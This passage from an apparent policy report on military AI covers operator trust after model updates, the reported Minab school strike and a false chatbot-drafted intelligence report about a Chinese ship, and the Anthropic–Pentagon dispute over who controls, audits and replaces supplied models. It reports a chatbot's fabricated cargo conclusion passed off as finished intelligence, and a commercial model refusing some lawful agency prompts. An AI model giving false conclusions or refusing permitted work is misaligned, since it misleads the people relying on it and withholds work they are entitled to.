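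These results may not apply to language models. The agents in the vehicle and convoy experiments displayed information about the plans they were proposing, whereas a language model can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that such explanations tend to fit what users expect, and cite research in which the explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. They suggest more careful wording. For example, a system could report that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators, rather than predict a 90 percent chance of an uprising. This seems sensible, since it could prompt an analyst to ask how many past cases there were.

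Explanations also fall short after an update, because an explanation of the current version's answer does not show an operator why the previous version gave a different one. Hatherley (2025) calls this "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. He proposes research into explanations that compare the two versions, but warns that they might be inaccurate and would give busy people more to read.

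An update may also change how often a system is right when it displays a given confidence figure. If the old version was right nine times out of ten when it displayed "90 percent" and the new one is right only seven times out of ten, an operator who has learned to rely on that figure will make more mistakes. Developers can check for this before release by comparing the displayed confidence with the actual results.

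The vehicle and convoy experiments used volunteers in simulators, so they are weak evidence about tired crews in combat. Participants also had enough time to read the explanations. A crew with ten seconds to decide may ignore even a good explanation, and in that case developers would do better to put the most important warning on the main display.

### Release notes for operators

The easiest remedy is to tell operators what has changed. Hatherley discusses "update cards", which would list a new version's performance, training data and known limits. He doubts that they would help much, because they describe the model in general, while an operator has to decide about a particular case. If the model changes every other day, there may not be enough time to write the cards or for operators to read them.

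The Army's 1991 warning to Patriot users about "very long run times" illustrates the first objection. The warning was true, but crews could not learn from it when to restart the computer. A note that a classifier is now "88 percent accurate" would be just as unhelpful to the operator in the earlier example, who needs to know about the 60 new errors.

Solomon and colleagues' results suggest that update notes would be better if they showed a few cases where the old and new versions behave differently. The results from their notice-only group do not show whether written notes work, because those participants could not accept or refuse an update. An easy test would be to give some operators a written summary, others a set of contrasting images and others nothing, and then count how many new errors each group caught.

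Contractors can find suitable images fairly easily. If the classifier in the example only has to decide whether an image contains a tank, its two versions disagree on exactly 200 of the 1,000 images, made up of 60 new errors and 140 corrected ones. An operator would see about three of the new errors in 50 images picked at random from the whole set, but about 15 in 50 picked from the 200 disagreements. However, the test images may be classified information, in which case the military might have to prepare the examples itself.

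### Retraining after each update

Workers in the web game recovered after a disruptive update, so practice with the new version evidently helps. But they learned from the result of every decision. An operator whose targets lie behind enemy lines may wait weeks to find out whether a decision was right, or never find out. Retraining on cases with known answers could provide some of the missing feedback.

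Probasco and colleagues recommend that operators qualify through classroom study and practical experience, and that commanders frequently reassess whether a whole unit can use the system properly. They also recommend giving units an AI safety officer to advise operators and record incidents. Militaries already handle other dangerous equipment in similar ways, but the paper does not test these recommendations.

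The kind of training matters. In one of the studies that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made participants better at judging their own performance, but their results with bad AI advice stayed about the same. An operator could similarly finish a course with a better idea of how often they make mistakes, yet make just as many. To find out whether retraining works, a military should therefore test operators' decisions, preferably on cases that the update has changed, as well as ask how confident they feel.

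Militaries can hardly retrain every operator after each update when software changes several times a day. Most of these changes do not affect what a model recognises, so operators could safely ignore them. The compatibility score could help identify the updates that need attention. For example, a military might require a short practice session whenever the score falls below 0.95 or any new errors involve protected sites. The right threshold is not yet known, and it would probably differ between a logistics tool and a targeting system.

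Separate updates also create a problem for training operators. Hatherley points out that two copies of a model can come to behave differently if their owners retrain them on different local data. A soldier who knows the system well might then misjudge the copy used by a new unit, much like the sailors who joined the McCain from a ship with different controls.

### Handlers who stay with one system

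*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) argues that people who work with opaque AI in war should be "handlers" instead of users, like the handlers of military working dogs. A dog's handler cannot fully explain its behaviour but learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks this ability comes more from familiarity than from technical knowledge, and illustrates the point by comparing a pet's owner with an animal psychologist who has never met the pet.

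A handler would join while the system was still in training, learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field, the handler would decide whether the system was safe to use and be responsible for the results. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have some say over retraining. Wood argues that a military could not simply buy a finished product, just as a person cannot buy a trained dog and expect it to obey.

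Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, also expect people to predict a system better as they get more familiar with it. Neither work tests this on operators. The web game offers some support, since workers could earn money only by getting to know Marvin. It also shows that familiarity can become a handicap after an update. A handler who took part in the retraining would have an advantage, because they could see the new errors before anyone else had to rely on the system.

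That handler might also be a poor judge of whether the retraining had worked. Solomon and colleagues' participants had supplied the corrections themselves, and those who saw only the familiar board accepted most of the harmful updates. A professional would have more experience, but also more time invested in the system. It would be safer to show handlers the cases where the old and new versions differ most, and to have somebody else also test the new version.

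Wood discusses several differences between AI and dogs, including that a fault in a shared model can affect many vehicles at once, whereas a frightened dog makes only one mistake. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, and suggests attaching the handler to the software and treating the vehicle as replaceable.

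The practical difficulties are at least as serious. A dog has one handler, but Maven has so many users that only a few could spend months with its developers, and those few might soon change posts. A company that trains a general language model for millions of civilian customers is unlikely to involve soldiers from the beginning. Soldiers could more realistically join when a contractor adapts the model for military use, but they would then miss much of the training that shaped its behaviour.

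Handlers seem best suited to systems with few operators and serious consequences, such as an armed drone or an air defence battery. To test the idea fairly, researchers would have to separate the effect of early involvement from that of extra practice. They could let some operators take part in a model's training and give others the same number of hours with the finished version. Both groups would then receive an update with new errors known to the researchers. If both groups caught the errors equally often, a longer ordinary course would be a simpler remedy.

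### Contractor and military maintenance

None of these experiments compares systems maintained by contractors with systems maintained by the military. They show that updates can disrupt operators' understanding, but the same update would presumably be just as disruptive if a government laboratory released it. Who maintains the system could still matter indirectly, for instance by affecting whether the old model remains available for comparison, how detailed the release notes are, or who has the authority to release an update.

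A small experiment could test whether automation bias depends on where operators think an update came from. Researchers could give all operators the same update, tell half that it came from the manufacturer and half that it came from their own service, and compare how carefully the two groups checked the results. The experiment would not show whether contractors repair faults faster or explain changes better.

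To run such an experiment, a military would need two maintenance teams, one from a company and one from the government, working in the same way on copies of the same system. Researchers could introduce the same faults into both copies, measure how long each team took to deliver a correction, and then count how many of each new version's errors the operators caught. The company would have to give the government team its code and training records, which many of the contracts GAO describes would not require.

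## Reports of AI-related errors in the 2026 Iran war

Members of Congress have cited two errors from the 2026 war with Iran as examples of military AI going wrong. In one, American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. In the other, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Most of the evidence on these cases comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, whereas researchers in the experiments on updates knew which answers were wrong. The US military does not appear to have published its findings on either case.

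### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. That morning Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school during lessons. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian officials put the toll above 175, according to the Reuters article *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

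The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, says that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the school got three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. These changes were visible in satellite images, and the school had a website.

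The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the military's central target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which directed the US campaign, reportedly used that label to set the missiles' coordinates and did not check it against newer images. A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that old data had caused the error. This is the best-supported part of the account because several news organisations reported it and the satellite images are consistent with it.

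An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The military also had several other chances to catch the mistake.

| Chance to catch the error | What is publicly known |
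|---|---|
| Later reviews of the building | The military reviewed it several times, but nobody updated the database |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target | Unclear whether Central Command used it |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Normal practice, but a reviewer who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason for doubt |
| Computer comparison of satellite images | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
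| Review by a military lawyer | Would have missed the error if the lawyer relied on the same label |

The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO warned of long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

### The case that people and old data were to blame

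Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes this case on the news site Semafor, drawing on former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign. A fixed site such as the naval base would normally come from a target list that Central Command has built over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find targets that are moving or still unknown. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school.

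Earlier cases support this reading. In 1999, long before Maven existed, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. Under US doctrine, targeting officers were already supposed to confirm a target's current status instead of accepting an earlier label.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Shanahan helped bring AI into the military and may be inclined to defend it, but his complaint about staffing is specific and fits the missed reviews.

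Much of Albergotti's article describes what would normally have happened, rather than what anyone saw happen in this case. It also appeared only 18 days after the strike, when the investigation had barely started.

### The case that software sped bad data into action

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's Claude built in, during the campaign. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, while Maven itself can suggest targets and help rank them. Neither account establishes that Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target.

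An article in Just Security argues that even if the software did not create the error, it may have "laundered" the old label by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. This is a hypothesis about what investigators might find, and the article also notes that officials considered an AI cause unlikely.

The hypothesis got some support in September. According to Erfan, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond this, because the officials described AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon had announced no conclusion.

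How much speed mattered depends on when the building became a target. If a careful check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. That would occupy 21 people for a full day without a break, but four people could do it in an ordinary working month. If the school had been on Central Command's list for years, the military had plenty of time to check it, and the pace of the first day is a poor excuse. Speed is a much better explanation if Maven moved the school up the list that morning.

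Speed could also have done harm indirectly. A command that can strike 1,000 targets in a day will act on more outdated records than one that can strike 100, even if the share of bad records is the same. If the command has also cut the staff who check the records, each record gets less attention. So even if the database was at fault, the software may have contributed. To settle the matter, investigators would need Maven's logs, which might show how the building reached the strike list and how long anyone looked at it.

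### Who could have corrected the record

Operators could evidently see that the DIA had classified the building as military. It is not publicly known whether their screens also showed the date of that classification or of the image it was based on. Seeing "last confirmed seven years ago" beside a target would at least have given an officer a reason to ask for a new image.

More than six years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, and the label had been wrong for about a decade. Correcting it should have been quick, because somebody only had to change a database entry. The military had noticed the fault, but the report did not reach the people who could act on it, so the delay came before any engineer would have been involved.

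A government agency kept the database, government officers used it, and a government analyst's note got lost. No published account shows that a fault in Palantir's or Anthropic's product, a slow repair or a contract term contributed to the strike. A contractor may have played a role, but this is an inference. For example, Palantir could have designed Maven to warn about old records or to compare targets with public maps. It is unknown whether Palantir offered such a check or the military asked for one.

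According to The Decoder, some targeting experts now want that kind of automated check, with a person reviewing anything suspicious. Such a check could well have flagged the school. But someone would still have to act on the warning, and in this case the military had reviewed the building repeatedly without updating its record.

### The unfinished investigation

Reuters first reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry pointed to US forces. A fuller investigation began that month and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise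 missile base, but the satellite images suggest that it stood beside the base, behind its own fence.

By 19 June the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Five days later President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week, and for a plan to prevent another such strike. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing".

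PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) adds that officials involved in the inquiry said the United States knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in this claim, although the Reuters report of 5 March shows that US forces were suspected within days.

The secrecy affects repair as well as accountability. Correcting the entry for one building leaves other old entries in the same database unchanged. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it has rechecked those entries or connected the analyst's tool to the database, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault that led to the strike still exists.

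### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the other case public in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN exclusive published on 18 September and based on accounts from four people familiar with the episode. In the spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

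Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) carries an extract in which two of the four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had written it with the help of AI. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and officials called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

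The analyst worked at Special Operations Command and used information from its Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains how the error became a report:

1. The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
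2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other signals, and reached the wrong conclusion.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the conclusion into the military's standard report format.
4. The report went out, looking like any other finished piece of intelligence.

Nobody has published the report or the chatbot's answer. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters responded to its questions. The other news stories repeat CNN's account, so they do not confirm it independently. The claim that the boarding nearly caused a war is one source's opinion. China might have only protested, although boarding its ship by force would clearly have been dangerous.

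### A false conclusion in a familiar format

The commanders who received the report apparently could not tell that its main conclusion came from a chatbot, since officials discovered this only when they investigated. The analyst may have shown automation bias, but the commanders made a different mistake, because they did not know they were relying on a machine. They trusted the report's format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless something in the report indicated that AI had been used.

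A label on the conclusion and a link to the manifest would have made the report easier to check. The Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable. But Schuler, citing CNN, reports that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output, and that different organisations use different tools and procedures.

A rare and alarming conclusion also needs more checking than an ordinary one. Hardly any ships carry nuclear weapons parts, so even a chatbot that seldom misreads a manifest could raise more false alarms than real ones. Patriot could do the same among thousands of friendly aircraft. An analyst should check the original manifest before anyone launches aircraft.

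The analyst could have corrected the error immediately. After the report went out, any reader with access to the underlying intelligence could have questioned it. Officials questioned it in time, perhaps because a boarding takes a while to prepare, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had at most about a minute. CNN did not report what prompted the closer look or how long the report had been circulating, so nobody can calculate how quickly the military noticed the fault.

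Calling off the operation limited the damage but did not fix the underlying fault. It is not publicly known whether anyone changed the chatbot, withdrew the report from every office that had received it, or warned other analysts. If no one did, the chatbot could make a similar mistake about another ship.

There is even less evidence about a contractor's role than in the Minab case, because the chatbot's supplier is unknown. Ynet reported that it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial product or a system built for the government. The classified data suggest that the chatbot ran on a government network, but a company could still have supplied the model. A former senior official told CNN that internal government tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

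If a company did supply the model, it may never have heard about the error. Its engineers would need the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer to reproduce the fault, and both probably contained classified information. Using a contractor could plausibly delay a repair in this way, but there is no evidence that it did here. A government team without the right clearances would have had the same difficulty.

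### Requests for independent reviews

In March, months before the story of the ship came out, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the strikes on Iran, according to Albergotti.

The day after CNN's report, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general, internal watchdogs who can examine an agency's records, to investigate both cases. They wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in a letter that Targeted News Service lists as dated 19 September. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the senators wanted the inspectors to have unrestricted access, to publish more of what they found, and to look for other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting that the military had not disclosed.

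The senators wrote of an "AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" in Minab and a "potential AI-hallucination" (a false answer made up by a model) in the report on the ship. They attributed both descriptions to public reports, so the letter is not new evidence about either case. They also complained that the Pentagon had harassed a contractor, an AI company that was reluctant to allow the use of its products in fully autonomous operations, but they did not claim that this dispute had caused either error.

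Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited both cases again in an October letter to President Trump, which mainly concerned his reported use of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They wrote that Americans had a right to know if schoolchildren had died because of "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". No public evidence shows that a chatbot recommended striking the school. Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed briefing by 11 November on records, vendor contracts and past incidents involving chatbots. It is unclear whether the White House gave that briefing, or whether any inspector general has opened the reviews the senators requested.

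## Contracts and rules: who may change, withdraw or inspect a supplied model

If a company supplied the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship, its engineers would probably need access to the question and the answer to repair it. The contract often settles whether they get that access. It can also settle who chooses the model's version, who may go back to an earlier one, and what happens if the company stops supplying the model.

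### What a military gets when it rents a model

A military that owns a program outright can keep a copy and pay anyone to change it, but one that rents a model may only run it for a limited time and under certain conditions. The company usually does not let customers examine or alter the weights, and only the company can produce the next version.

The company's control over the current version depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts the model itself can replace it overnight. If a cloud provider or main contractor runs a copy on a classified network, the company may lose all access to that copy.

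The clearest public description of a model on military networks is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin's ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using versions of Claude made for national security customers. After handing over a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. A safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. Most of these facts come from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not dispute them.

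Under this arrangement, the model stays the same until somebody replaces it, so operators have time to learn its weaknesses. But the developer cannot see faults in use, so it has to wait for someone in the military to report them. Anthropic also cannot patch a Claude model like an ordinary program. It has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A fault in the model may therefore last for months, although engineers can sometimes get around it sooner by changing the software or instructions around the model.

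Some faults are easier to fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic says it worked promptly with its partners and the government once it learned of the problem. The ruling gives no dates, so the response time is unknown.

Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems and monitor how well they work. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) add in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts did not secure the right to do so. A rival hired to replace a faulty model might have neither the first company's training data nor the military's operational data.

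### Six points of control

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list six things a state must control to keep "decision sovereignty", their term for authority over decisions that AI supports. The last column of the table applies their list to Claude before March 2026, mostly using facts from Judge Lin's ruling.

| Control over | What it means | Who had it for Claude |
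|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The Pentagon, except for two uses that the contract ruled out |
| Routing | Which model or person gets each task | Probably shared between the military and platform companies such as Palantir |
| Version | Which version runs, and when it changes | The Pentagon approved new versions, but only Anthropic could make them |
| Constraints | What the system refuses to do | Anthropic through training and contract terms, the Pentagon through its own rules |
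| Audit | Logs and the history of an answer | Anthropic could not see prompts, but knew how it had trained the model |
| Action | Final approval | The military |

Wei and Shu also describe how a supplier can influence military decisions without formal authority over them and without bad intentions. It can write limits into a model or a contract, change the version, threaten to withdraw, or withhold information that an auditor needs. Users may also gradually adapt their work to whatever the product does well.

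Wei and Shu recommend treating models as replaceable parts. State-owned software would assign tasks, apply limits, keep logs and send important decisions to a person. Every model would return its answers in a common format, so that another could replace it. They also recommend that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

A military could answer that useful question by switching off a model during an exercise. The logs would also help engineers find the cause of a fault. But in the paper Wei and Shu present a design they favour, keep its technical details secret and report no tests.

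Under this design, replacing Anthropic in Maven would still leave the military dependent on Palantir, which owns much of the software around the models. To own that software, the Pentagon would need engineers to build and maintain it, and Kane and Chaudhry report that it does not have enough machine learning engineers. Two models that share a common format can also fail in different places, so operators would still have to learn the new model's errors.

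### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. The Pentagon gave its offices and contractors 180 days, until about the beginning of September, to remove the company's products.

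The Pentagon mainly argued that it could not let a company decide which lawful operations the company's software would support. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He was also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for an operation that depends on it.

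Anthropic replied that it was not trying to choose the military's operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from what the company knew about how its models behave and fail. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it feared that the law did not yet account for what AI could do in surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

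Two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside one designation, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a separate designation (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)) and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

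On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting the request, Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

The courts' disagreement over new versions is the most relevant to dependence. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation, but later told Judge Lin that its real concern was a deliberately corrupted new version. She answered that many technology suppliers could do the same and nothing suggested Anthropic would. The appeals court's majority thought Anthropic's influence over each new version was enough, whatever its motives, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize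 AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes that passage and reports that the dissenting judge read the law as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts.

Both rulings are consistent with a supplier having no control over the copy in use but a great deal of control over the next one. A military could keep running the old copy if its licence allowed it, but nobody would repair its faults.

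### What users said about replacing Claude

The dispute is better evidence about what it takes to replace a model than about what happens when a supplier withdraws, because the customer ended the arrangement. The Pentagon also had six months' notice, which a military might not get if a supplier went bankrupt.

Even with this notice, users expected trouble. Before the ban, an official had admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). After the ban, an IT contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's technical staff hated the decision because operators had finally become comfortable with AI (republished in Air Force Times, 2026). The contractor also said xAI's Grok often answered the same question in different ways. Some staff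 went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay it in the hope of a settlement.

People had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). One source said Palantir would have to find another model and rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon had allowed about six months, so by his estimate some users could have gone another six to twelve months without a certified replacement.

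An official quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) said the military had spent hundreds of hours training the model, and that a command would get worse results from a model it had trained less. Judge Lin's ruling describes deployed Claude models as fixed, so the official may have meant preparing data, prompts and procedures. That work would take a lot of time to repeat, but the military might be able to reuse much of it if it kept good records.

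Most of these witnesses were anonymous, and several depended on Claude in their daily work. They were also predicting the effects of a change that had only just begun. The official who described the hundreds of hours of training thought Central Command had enough other AI tools to continue its operations unaffected. Another told Reuters that developers should not rely on a single tool.

The public still does not know how long the replacement took. In late October, nearly two months after the deadline, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. The reports they cite for the Pentagon's continuing difficulties, however, date from March.

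The Pentagon responded partly by finding more suppliers. Its May 2026 agreements with eight other companies cover "lawful operational use" on classified networks, wording that avoids the argument it had with Anthropic. With several models approved, losing one should do less damage. But each model has to stay up to date and pass its own tests, and operators have to practise with a substitute before they need it.

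### A supplier's limits as a safeguard

There is a good case for letting a supplier restrict how customers use its model. The supplier sees the results of tests that the buyer may never run. If those tests show that the model is unreliable at some task, a contractual ban on that use makes the warning harder to ignore. Without a ban, operators can be left unaware of a known weakness. The Army knew from its own tests that the Patriot missile system could misclassify aircraft, but it did not tell its crews.

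There are also strong arguments against letting suppliers restrict how the military uses a model. A company does not know the military situation, and voters cannot remove its executives. A crew with less than a minute to decide, as the Patriot crews had in 2003, has no time to ask the supplier for an exception. Anthropic's limits on military use were also purely contractual, so they could not have stopped a user from ignoring them. Commercial versions of a model may refuse a request outright, and refusing a lawful, urgent request can itself be a fault.

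Kane and Chaudhry accept that leaving decisions about proper use to private companies causes problems. But they think the Pentagon's claim to be the only judge is weaker because it cannot adequately test what it buys. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 nevertheless requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit its use of their technology. This removes those companies as a source of warnings before the Pentagon has developed another source.

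The reasons behind a limit are probably more useful to operators than the limit itself. A crew told only "Do not use this model to select targets" learns very little about when the model fails. Test results showing that it confuses two kinds of vehicle at dusk would help even operators who are using it as permitted. A contract could require the company to hand over such results and leave the final decision to a named official, who would have to give reasons for overriding a warning. This would remove the company's veto and prevent the official from later claiming that nobody knew of the problem.

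### Who decides what counts as a threat

A contractor can also influence decisions through the software around a model. Command platforms sort information into categories such as "threat", "ready" or "crisis". These categories and the rules that connect them are called an ontology. Kamien (2026) argues in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* that contractors own these definitions as intellectual property and can change them without telling the people who rely on them.

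Suppose a platform warns that an enemy is preparing to attack whenever at least 50 vehicles gather near a border. An engineer raises the threshold to 80 because users have complained about false alarms. The next day 60 vehicles gather and the platform gives no warning. The sensors and software worked as designed, so an ordinary test for coding errors would find nothing wrong. An operator who still relies on the old threshold may conclude that the situation is calm.

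This kind of fault is hard to notice because its only symptom is a missing warning. An experienced analyst might still think the movements look dangerous. But Kamien writes that if the rule is secret, the analyst cannot show her commander where the software's assumptions differ from her own judgement.

AI may make such changes more common. A coding assistant tidying up a program could merge or rename categories without accounting for their particular meanings in military doctrine. US law already requires major weapons programmes to use a modular open systems approach, which means building systems from parts that connect in standard ways. Kamien points out that the requirement covers how programs exchange data, and that two platforms can exchange the word "ready" perfectly while defining it differently.

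Congress has told the Pentagon to set common standards for ontologies, but as of March 2026 the process had not reached the main command platforms. Kamien proposes a board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and scholars to approve definitions and record every change. Kamien runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products, and discloses an interest in how the military awards contracts.

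The article does not document a case in which an update quietly changed a definition and misled a commander, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown. Some of the contractors' definitions may come from soldiers, since operators had a large part in developing Maven. Government ownership does not guarantee accuracy. The Defense Intelligence Agency controlled the label on the school in Minab, and that label was wrong for about a decade.

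To prevent another such error, Kamien suggests giving classifications an expiry date. Software would not pass on an expired "military facility" label until someone had checked it again. Kamien thinks the military can require this only if it owns the ontology. The military could probably also require it by contract, if it did so before becoming too dependent on the product to bargain. People would still have to do the checks, and expiry dates would not help a command that ignored them during a war.

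A board would also slow some repairs. If it met once a month, a wrong threshold could stay in use for weeks after engineers had written the correction. Letting a commander approve urgent changes, with the board reviewing them later, would reduce this delay. For routine updates, a list of every changed category and threshold would take little work to produce and might be enough.

### Directive 3000.09 and the systems outside it

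The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, has fairly specific requirements on operator understanding. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and displays readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Training must cover what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. After a software change, testers must check that important safety features still work.

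These requirements cover both weapons that select and attack targets on their own and weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* explains that they do not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. The reasoning is that a person still makes the decision. The directive would therefore cover a vision model inside an armed drone but not a similar model that suggests targets on a Maven screen, although either could mistake a bus for a military truck.

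Some rules still apply when officers use decision-support systems. US targeting doctrine requires officers to identify a target positively, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review. But these steps check the target, and an officer can complete them without knowing where the software tends to fail. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has already shaped the decision by the time these checks take place, because it determines which options people see.

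The proposals would extend the directive to decision-support systems and require one named person to be accountable for each engagement. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The systems would keep logs and a readable account of their reasoning, and operators, commanders and technical staff would be trained in how the systems fail.

The logs seem clearly worthwhile. Reviewing every target at every stage would take much more work. A command that received 1,000 suggestions in a day, as Central Command reportedly did at the start of the Iran campaign, would need many more reviewers or have to strike fewer targets. It might also rush the reviews, and the rule would then produce records of checks that caught nothing. A readable account of a model's reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer.

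### British and NATO principles

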